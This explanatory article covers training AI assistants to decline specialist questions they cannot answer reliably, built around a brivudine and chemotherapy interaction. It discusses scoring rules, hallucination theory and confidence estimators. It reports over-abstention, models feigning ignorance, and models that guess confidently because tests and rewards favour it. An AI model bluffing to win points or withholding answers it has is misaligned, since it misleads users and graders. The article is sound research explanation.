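# Training AI assistants to decline specialist questions beyond their reliable knowledge

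## What it means for an assistant to decline a specialist question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. People now ask them questions that they used to take to a doctor, pharmacist or lawyer. A model's knowledge of these fields is wide but uneven, and the model can write a fluent answer even where that knowledge is poor. An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because the model's knowledge is too unreliable. Researchers want to know how to train assistants to abstain at the right moments, what users lose when an assistant abstains, and how someone who does not know the subject can check that it did so properly.

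### One drug question and five replies

A patient with bowel cancer takes capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet that the body converts into the drug 5-fluorouracil (5-FU). She develops shingles, and a doctor who does not know she is on chemotherapy prescribes the antiviral brivudine. She asks an assistant whether she can take the two drugs together.

A patient must not take brivudine with a drug of the 5-FU family, because brivudine blocks the breakdown of 5-FU, which can then build up to a fatal level. Even after finishing a course of brivudine, a patient has to wait at least four weeks before starting such a drug, according to *WARNINGS ABOUT BRIVUDINE (ZOSTEX)* (2012), an article in the independent German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm. By 2008 the German drug regulator, BfArM, knew of seven deaths; by 2012 it had recorded seven more suspected cases in Germany, three of them fatal. BfArM's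 *Dear Doctor Letter (Rote-Hand-Brief) on Zostex® (brivudine)* and the current *S1 guidelines of the German Society of Neurology for Viral Meningoencephalitis* both rule out the combination. The other common shingles drugs (aciclovir, valaciclovir and famciclovir) do not carry this risk, which makes "no interaction" a very plausible wrong answer.

The assistant could reply in at least five ways:

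- **Correct answer:** "No. Brivudine can raise 5-FU to a fatal level. Do not take it, and call your oncologist."
- **Wrong answer:** "Yes. Shingles antivirals do not interact with capecitabine."
- **Hedged answer:** "Probably yes, though I am not certain."
- **Abstention:** "I don't know whether these two drugs interact."
- **Referral:** "Ask your pharmacist before you take them."

A hedge is an answer with words or numbers that signal doubt. The patient still gets an answer, and in this case it is wrong. A disclaimer ("I am not a doctor") is a caution that an assistant attaches to its answers however confident it is, so it carries no information about this particular question.

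A referral such as "ask your pharmacist" is harder to classify. After an answer, it works as a disclaimer. On its own, it withholds the answer without giving a reason, which might be ignorance or a developer's rule about medical advice. It can still be good advice, because a pharmacist can consult ordinary interaction-checking software. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* that such software finds every pair in its database.

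Abstention rates depend on how researchers define abstention. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about UK government services and found abstention rates between 0 and 1.6%. If a reply answered the question but added a disclaimer or recommended seeing an expert, they counted it as an answer, because official advice is full of such cautions. Counting those replies as abstentions would have produced a higher figure.

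### Four reasons not to answer

An assistant may have good reason to withhold an answer even when the model's own knowledge is not the problem. The answer may be unknown to everyone, such as how brivudine behaves alongside a compound that no one has ever tested with it. The question may also leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of unanswerable questions, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg but does not mention the dog's weight. Finally, the answer could do harm. Someone who asks how to poison a relative with a drug interaction should get a safety refusal, however well the model knows the pharmacology.

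The shingles patient's question is complete and harmless, and pharmacologists know the answer. The only good reason to decline it is that the model lacks the fact. Strictly speaking, abstention refers only to declining for this reason.

Much of the literature uses "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces abstention to three sources (the query, the model's knowledge and human values) and counts both hedges and safety refusals as forms of it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) keeps the same three sources. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrow sense, which it calls epistemic abstention. Every question in its tests has a verifiable answer, and the model should abstain only when its candidate answer lacks support.

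The looser usage makes some evidence less relevant than it looks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) observes that AbstentionBench sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable, with no separate class for questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. The shingles question would belong in that class. Itai and colleagues do test for missing knowledge, but they ask about invented things, such as who wrote a novel that does not exist. A model could learn to spot made-up titles without learning the limits of its knowledge about real drugs.

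Refusing for safety and declining for lack of knowledge seem to rely partly on the same processes inside a model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of prompts and compared the internal activity they produced in six fairly small models. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Because of this partial overlap, a developer who trains one kind of refusal may also change the other.

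A model that "lacks the fact" may never have stored it, or may have stored it but be unable to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly available.

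So a model may answer the patient's question wrongly in one wording but correctly in another, or after longer reasoning. Wikipedia facts are also an easier test than most, since developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when choosing training text. A warning that appears mainly in drug bulletins may not be stored at all.

### Four outcomes, and who can see them

For a question with a known answer, it matters both whether the model would have got it right if it had to answer and whether it answered or declined.

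| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **It would have been right** | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
| **It would have been wrong** | Hallucination | Proper abstention |

The two errors are hallucination and over-abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, and the confident "Yes" to the patient is one. The hedged "Probably yes" is just as wrong, but studies differ on whether to count a hedged error as a hallucination. Over-abstention means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. Often this is an honest misjudgement, but a model that has the answer and still says "I don't know" is feigning ignorance. The patient cannot tell the difference.

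Most test reports don't divide the right-hand column. OpenAI, for instance, sorts replies into accurate answers, errors and a single group of abstentions. Zong and colleagues divide the column by asking the model for its best guess after each "I don't know" and marking the guess right or wrong. That gives a fair estimate, though Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the same model might guess differently after more reasoning.

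A non-expert grader, meaning a person or a model that judges answers without being able to answer the question itself, can usually see whether the assistant answered or declined (the column), but not whether its answer is, or would have been, correct (the row). The patient can't tell which of "No, it can kill you" and "Yes, it is safe" is correct, because both are fluent. "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the assistant could have answered correctly. With an answer key, the grader can separate right answers from wrong ones in the left-hand column. To do the same for the right-hand column, the grader must also make the assistant guess at the questions it declined. Graders can also misjudge the column. The small language model that Kirichenko and colleagues used to decide whether a reply was an abstention was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled by hand.

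### Coverage, risk and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a hospital asks an assistant ten drug-interaction questions. If the assistant answers all ten and gets four wrong, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. If it instead declines three of the questions it would have got wrong and one it would have got right, it answers six and gets one wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and risk to about 17%.

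A second assistant declines five of the ten questions without being able to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, and withholds three right answers and two wrong ones. Its coverage is 50%, but its risk is still 40%, the same as if it had answered all ten. Zong and colleagues measure the difference between the two assistants by adding the share of would-be errors that the model declined to the share of would-be correct answers that it gave, then subtracting one. The first assistant scores 3/4 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58, and the second scores 2/4 + 3/6 − 1, or zero.

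The same example shows why a hallucination rate means little unless its denominator is given. The first assistant's single mistake is 17% of the questions it answered, 10% of all the questions, and 20% of the five it did not answer correctly.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, eight in ten of them are right. Calibration alone doesn't show an assistant which questions to decline. A model that answers six of ten questions correctly and states 60% confidence on all ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing among them. Even when confidence does separate good answers from bad ones, someone has to choose the correctness threshold, the probability of being right above which the assistant should answer. That choice depends on how much harm a wrong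 answer would do.

### How developers train an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI notes that nothing in that text labels statements as true or false. The model masters spelling because it follows patterns, but an arbitrary fact that appears only a few times has no pattern from which the model could infer it. The brivudine case is arguably worse, because the pattern across the better-known shingles drugs points to the wrong answer.

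The later stages, which Kirichenko and colleagues set out in their usual order, turn this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample questions paired with the replies they want it to imitate. Those replies can include "I don't know". Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning a model on facts absent from its pretraining data made it more likely to hallucinate.

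The next stage is training from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply a person would prefer, and then adjust the assistant until its replies score well. Other methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, typically in mathematics or coding, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, describe a typical scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for putting the final answer in the right format. It doesn't penalize wrong answers or give extra points for admitting ignorance. They argue that such rewards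 can make a model more likely to answer confidently on weak evidence, since a correct final answer may come from sound reasoning or a lucky shortcut.

### Why specialist questions are the hard case

Specialist facts are rare in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), stresses that most knowledge on the web appears infrequently. *NanoKnow* (2026) measured the effect of frequency on a small model with public training text. When the model answered from memory, it was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answer appeared in five or fewer. In the larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested, rare facts were nearly as likely as popular ones to be stored, but the models recalled them less often, by a gap that often exceeded 25 percentage points.

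Training text probably contains little about brivudine. Several European countries license the drug but the United States does not, according to the review *Herpes Simplex Virus and Varicella Zoster Virus Infections in Cancer Patients*, so American medical writing has little reason to discuss it. Language models handled common drug interactions well but failed on rare ones, and on guidelines newer than their training text, according to a 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*. Blotske and colleagues had earlier asked three models to find the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs, and the models missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that a patient should never combine. Those models were small and are now well out of date, so the figure does not show how current assistants would perform.

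Errors can also do serious harm. The patient who is wrongly told "Yes" may die. Zong and colleagues begin with a legal case in which an injured person asks how long they have to file a claim and is confidently told a year. If the limit is actually six months, the person may lose the claim before anyone notices the mistake.

The person asking a specialist question usually cannot spot a mistake in the answer. In a study of HIV medication advice, *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, the chatbot Doubao gave two hours as the gap to leave between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid, but the correct gap is four hours. Someone who did not already know this would see nothing wrong with the answer. A rater without pharmacy training, asked to choose between that reply and "I don't know", would be no better able than the patient to spot the error, and the rater's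 choice would be used to train the reward model.

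## Theory: when declining beats guessing, and why training favours guessing

A simple scoring rule turns the harm of a wrong answer into a correctness threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty.

### The break-even probability

If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

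points. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the correctness threshold, t. At L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and an assistant that answers at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average.

| Error penalty (L) | Correctness threshold (t) | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
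| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern-recognition machines that can reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual form, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and the machine classifies only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) makes this equivalent to the form with L. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, or L = 4, where the machine must be more than 80% sure. It makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure, so the machine only has to judge reliably whether the probability is above the threshold.

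Papers on language models use various scales, but only the ratio of penalty to reward affects when a model should answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, which is the same rule divided by 1 + L. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives 4 points for a correct answer and deducts at most 2 for a wrong one. L is therefore at most 0.5, so a model should answer whenever it is more than one-third sure. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so declining never scores better on average than answering unless L is above 1.

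A single penalty for every mistake fits medicine poorly, because some mistakes are much worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty, or decline if declining has a lower one. Suppose the penalty is 100 for wrongly telling the patient "safe", 5 for wrongly telling her "dangerous" (she goes without a useful drug for a few days), and 1 for sending her to a pharmacist. If an assistant is 95% sure the combination is safe, its expected penalty is 5 for answering "safe" and 4.75 for answering "dangerous", so it should decline. With these penalties, it needs to be more than 99% sure before it says "safe", but only more than 80% sure before it says "dangerous".

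Chow's paper also shows how to work out a system's error rate from how often it rejects. Suppose raising the threshold from 80% to 90% makes an assistant decline 100 more questions. If its probabilities are accurate, it would have got between 10 and 20 of them wrong. Repeating this calculation for every higher threshold gives the expected number of errors among the questions it still answers, and no answer key is needed. This would suit a non-expert grader, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the grader can't check that without an answer key.

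### Why guessing wins on most tests

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. That amounts to setting L at 0. The threshold is then also 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A model with no information about someone's birthday can pick a date and be right one time in 365. Over 1,000 such questions, it scores about three points and makes about 997 false statements. A model that says "I don't know" every time scores nothing and ranks lower.

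Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, built a theory of hallucination partly on this point. They published it as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that abstaining is never the best reply on a test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof, which they call trivial, is that abstaining always earns 0, while at least one answer has some chance of earning 1. The result also holds for a model that can search the web, because a guess can still earn 1 when the search fails.

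In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software. Nine of the ten grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score each reply from 1 to 10. Judging by its rubric, an "I don't know" could still score below a passable answer containing hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam and some of the others also use language models as graders, which will occasionally accept a bluff and so slightly raise the expected score from guessing.

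Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more specialised hallucination tests will help. They contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on nearly every other test its developer cares about.

This argument is weakest in the step from tests to training. Developers who tune models to do well on leaderboards plausibly also teach them to guess, but the preprint doesn't measure how much hallucination this causes. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where the typical scheme that Li and colleagues describe doesn't penalise wrong answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training from human preferences as a separate source of error, since raters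 prefer replies that agree with them.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Models make false statements before anyone has tested them, so bad incentives could explain why hallucination persists but not why it begins. Kalai and colleagues show that models would make false statements even if every sentence in the pretraining text were true. Their argument links generating statements to classifying them as valid or invalid.

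Take a finite collection of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. A pretrained model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors. The same model can also serve as a classifier. The test for the classifier draws half its statements from the true training text and half at random from all the possible errors. If there are E possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The theorem is that

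error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Roughly, a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones, at no less than about twice the rate at which it misclassifies them.

The factor of two comes from considering the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

1. **It accepts a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. But the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
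2. **It rejects a true statement.** Suppose a share b of the true text falls below the cut-off. Those mistakes make up b/2 of the test. The model's own output falls below the cut-off about as often as the true text does, with δ as the difference. Valid statements can fill only a little of that low-probability output, since there are V of them at most and none has a probability above 1/E. The rest, at least b − V/E − δ, must be errors.

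Birthdays make a good check on the formula. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, never abstains, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half of its test wrong. Here δ is zero because the model gives no date a probability above the cut-off. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

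The first correction, V/E, is small when there are many ways to be wrong. When the theorem is applied to questions, V is the largest number of valid replies to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so V/E is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. This is true of the patient's question about brivudine if the only possible replies are "yes" and "no". Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions on which the model must pick an option. With two options, the error rate is at least the misclassification rate at some cut-off, and with four options it is at least one and a half times that rate.

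The second correction, δ, is the difference between how often true text and the model's own output land above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model's output landed there too rarely, training could easily bring the model closer to its training text by raising all the probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

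The theorem doesn't explain why a model fails to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Vempala said in a talk that the link is useful because researchers already understand the causes of misclassification much better. One cause is a model that suits the task poorly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Another cause is false training text, which a model may repeat. For specialist questions, the more important cause is that the model has rarely or never seen the relevant fact.

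### The floor that rare facts set

To study rare facts, Kalai and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which facts follow no pattern at all. The right answer to each question is a random pick from the possible answers and gives no clue to any other. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

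error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The error rate here is a share of all replies, including abstentions.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate in roughly 20% or more of its replies about birthdays. The third term lowers this guaranteed minimum when the training set is small. With δ at zero, the minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

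The proof is about facts that the model never saw. It uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many of those there are, so it doesn't show that models get facts wrong because they saw them only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many facts seen once suggest that many more are missing. Kalai and colleagues also construct a learner that memorises every fact it sees, even once, and errs only on those it has never seen. Its error rate is about the singleton rate, so the floor can't be much higher. Real models can do worse than this learner, since Calderon and colleagues found that they often fail to recall rare facts they have stored.

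Some of the assumptions make the model's task easier, namely that the training text contains no errors, that the questions people ask follow the same distribution as those in the training text, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these fail. The assumption that facts are purely random, however, makes the task harder. Drug interactions follow from chemistry, and a model that knows how the body breaks down 5-FU could in principle work out the danger of brivudine without having read about it. So the singleton floor doesn't strictly apply to drug interactions, and it seems a better fit for facts that nobody could work out, such as the filing deadline for a particular legal claim.

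### Why an abstaining model escapes

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem's bound does not force the program to make errors, because the program's δ is large. In the extreme case, a model answers every question with "I don't know" although its training text always gave an answer. All of the model's output then lies above the cut-off and none of the training text does, so δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. A model that never errs has to depart from its training text in this way, but pretraining discourages it from doing so. On a question it has never seen answered, even the ideal learner in the singleton proof outputs "I don't know" only as often as the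 training text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. That rate reflects how often people write "I don't know", which is unrelated to which questions the model can answer correctly.

This kind of calibration is about how closely the model's output matches its training text, so an assistant that abstains whenever it lacks a fact can have a large δ and still be well calibrated in its stated confidence.

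These results are compatible with a well-known 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises it, they define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. On that definition, "I don't know" is also a mismatch whenever a true answer exists. No model can answer everything correctly, and OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. But a model can still avoid false statements by declining, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why later training couldn't bring hallucination down to zero.

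Reaching zero errors is easy if usefulness doesn't matter. The database program avoids errors but can answer very few questions, and the theorem doesn't show how many questions a model would have to decline to reduce its errors to an acceptable level.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests that developers already use. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, and the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". A test that states its scoring this way has an open rubric. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Several human exams have worked like this, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Developers can also use these scores as a reward during training.

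Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in research on hallucination. Telling the model the penalty is newer, and a made-up example shows why it helps. On a test of 100 questions, a bold model answers all of them and gets 65 right, while a cautious model answers only 50 and gets 45 right.

| Error penalty (L) | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 45 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 |
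| 3 | −40 | 30 |
| 9 | −250 | 0 |

The bold model scores higher at L = 0, and the cautious one scores higher in every other row. If the test doesn't reveal L, neither model is better in general, and developers can keep disagreeing about which penalty is fair. If the test states L, a single model can be bold when errors carry no penalty and cautious when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

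The *Nature* article tests the effect of the scoring rule on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions published by OpenAI. The researchers gave the questions to four models, with and without the rule in the prompt. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, a consistency check that compares two answers to the same question and abstains if they differ.

Under plain accuracy, the check lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. This is roughly what one would expect, since the check only withholds answers and plain accuracy gives no credit for avoiding an error. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same check raised the models' scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, a drop of ten percentage points means losing about 430 correct answers. At L = 3, avoiding one error makes up for three lost correct answers, so stopping about 145 errors would offset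 that loss.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which is less than they would have earned by abstaining on every question. A model's total falls below zero exactly when the share of its answers that are right is below the threshold, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it doesn't address whether developers would train more honest models if the tests changed. The check catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as wrong birthdays tend to, but it misses errors that the model repeats, which matters for specialist questions. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that shingles antivirals don't interact with chemotherapy may well tell the patient so twice, and the check would let the answer through.

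### Do models follow a stated rule?

An open rubric helps only if models adjust to it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models the points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals on multiple-choice questions. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews this literature, leading models refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but still fell short of the best possible score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In RiskEval, another experiment covered by the review, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence the models had expressed in words. That suggests the models' stated confidence was a somewhat useful guide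 to their reliability, but the models didn't use it when deciding whether to answer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one study in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. In Zong and colleagues' tests, telling a small model, Llama-3-8B, that it could say "I don't know" made its coverage collapse. An experiment that adds a penalty and an "I don't know" option together therefore can't show which one had the effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) avoids this problem on its mathematics questions by offering "I don't know" even when there is no penalty. Its harshest prompt deducts 100 points for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at about 99%.

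A more practical objection is that users rarely state a threshold. The shingles patient will type only her question. A model that has learned to be careful when the prompt mentions penalties might go back to guessing when the prompt leaves them out.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty for a mistake should ideally reflect the real harm it does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They argue for stating a threshold anyway, mainly because it makes a test fair even if the threshold is arbitrary or random. They also allow for putting the threshold in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the assistant. A hospital could set it at 99% and a quiz app at zero, without users having to think about it. Vempala likewise expects the target to change with the context.

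This is a reasonable answer for a hospital's own assistant. It is less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, where the same system message covers a question about a film and one about chemotherapy. The chatbot would have to infer from the question how much a mistake would matter, and a test that always states the threshold gives it no practice at that.

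## Studies of whether models can tell what they do not know

A model can apply a correctness threshold only if it has an internal signal of how likely its answers are to be right. Without that signal, training can make the model decline more often but can't teach it which questions to decline.

A confidence estimator is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be correct. Most estimators draw on one of four signals: the probabilities the model assigns to words, the agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model states, and patterns in its internal activity. Researchers usually compare estimators by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so an estimator can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

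### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this measure of confidence on a wide range of questions. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size.

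The method works less well on free text, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. A model that is sure about the first US president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so each looks doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model answer first, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "A" P(True).

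With no examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples made it reasonably accurate. It also improved when the model saw five of its answers to a question before judging one of them, though this helped less with long answers such as computer programs. Models of every size judged a smaller model's answers more easily than their own, perhaps because a model tends to write what it already rates as plausible.

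When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above" in the same experiments, accuracy and calibration fell. Even the largest model picked that option too rarely, which suggests that models may have trouble abstaining. A model trained from human preferences also looked badly calibrated, but flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning could harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment would fix.

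### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually write with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at Oxford treat this variation as a sign that the model may be wrong. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names G12D, a different mutation. They call wrong answers that depend on chance confabulations.

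Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Take the share p of answers in each group and add up −p × ln p over all the groups.

Here are some made-up results for the sotorasib question.

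| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 G12C | 0 |
| 9 G12C, 1 G12D | 0.33 |
| 6 G12C, 3 G12D, 1 some other protein | 0.90 |
| 10 different proteins | 2.30 |

Without the second step, ten wordings of "G12C" would count as ten different answers and score 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the score by its maximum so that results run from 0 to 1. On this scale, the third row would score 0.39.

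Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may since have narrowed. Semantic entropy also raised a false alarm when a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", because it treated these as different answers.

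### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. For many commercial models, this is also the only signal outsiders can get without repeated sampling. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what these reports measure. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The model was not told about this later choice during the first stage.

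In four models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of one set of science and engineering questions, which made the rating useless there. But stated confidence predicted well whether a model would later stand by its answer. Across eight models and all the test conditions, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for that choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

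Even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, it could predict a model's choice to answer or decline better than it predicts correctness, because the model might decline whenever the estimate is low. To test this explanation, Kumaran statistically removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a readiness to answer that has little to do with being correct.

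That test is convincing only where token probabilities measure the evidence for an answer well. In models that reason before answering, much of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons with these models. Asking a reasoning model for its confidence may therefore be worthwhile, but these models had about as large a bias towards commitment as the others.

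### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the model's next answer will be right. Researchers also use probes to look for answers that are encoded in the activations but missing from the model's output.

In an early method related to the probe, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then retrained the model with an extra output that predicted from the question alone how often it would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged. They recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it answered, and averaged them separately for questions it went on to get right and wrong.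 The probe scores a new question by its position along the direction between the two averages. As few as 160 labelled questions gave good results. On trivia, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.826 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of six models, compared with 0.580 for the model's stated confidence.

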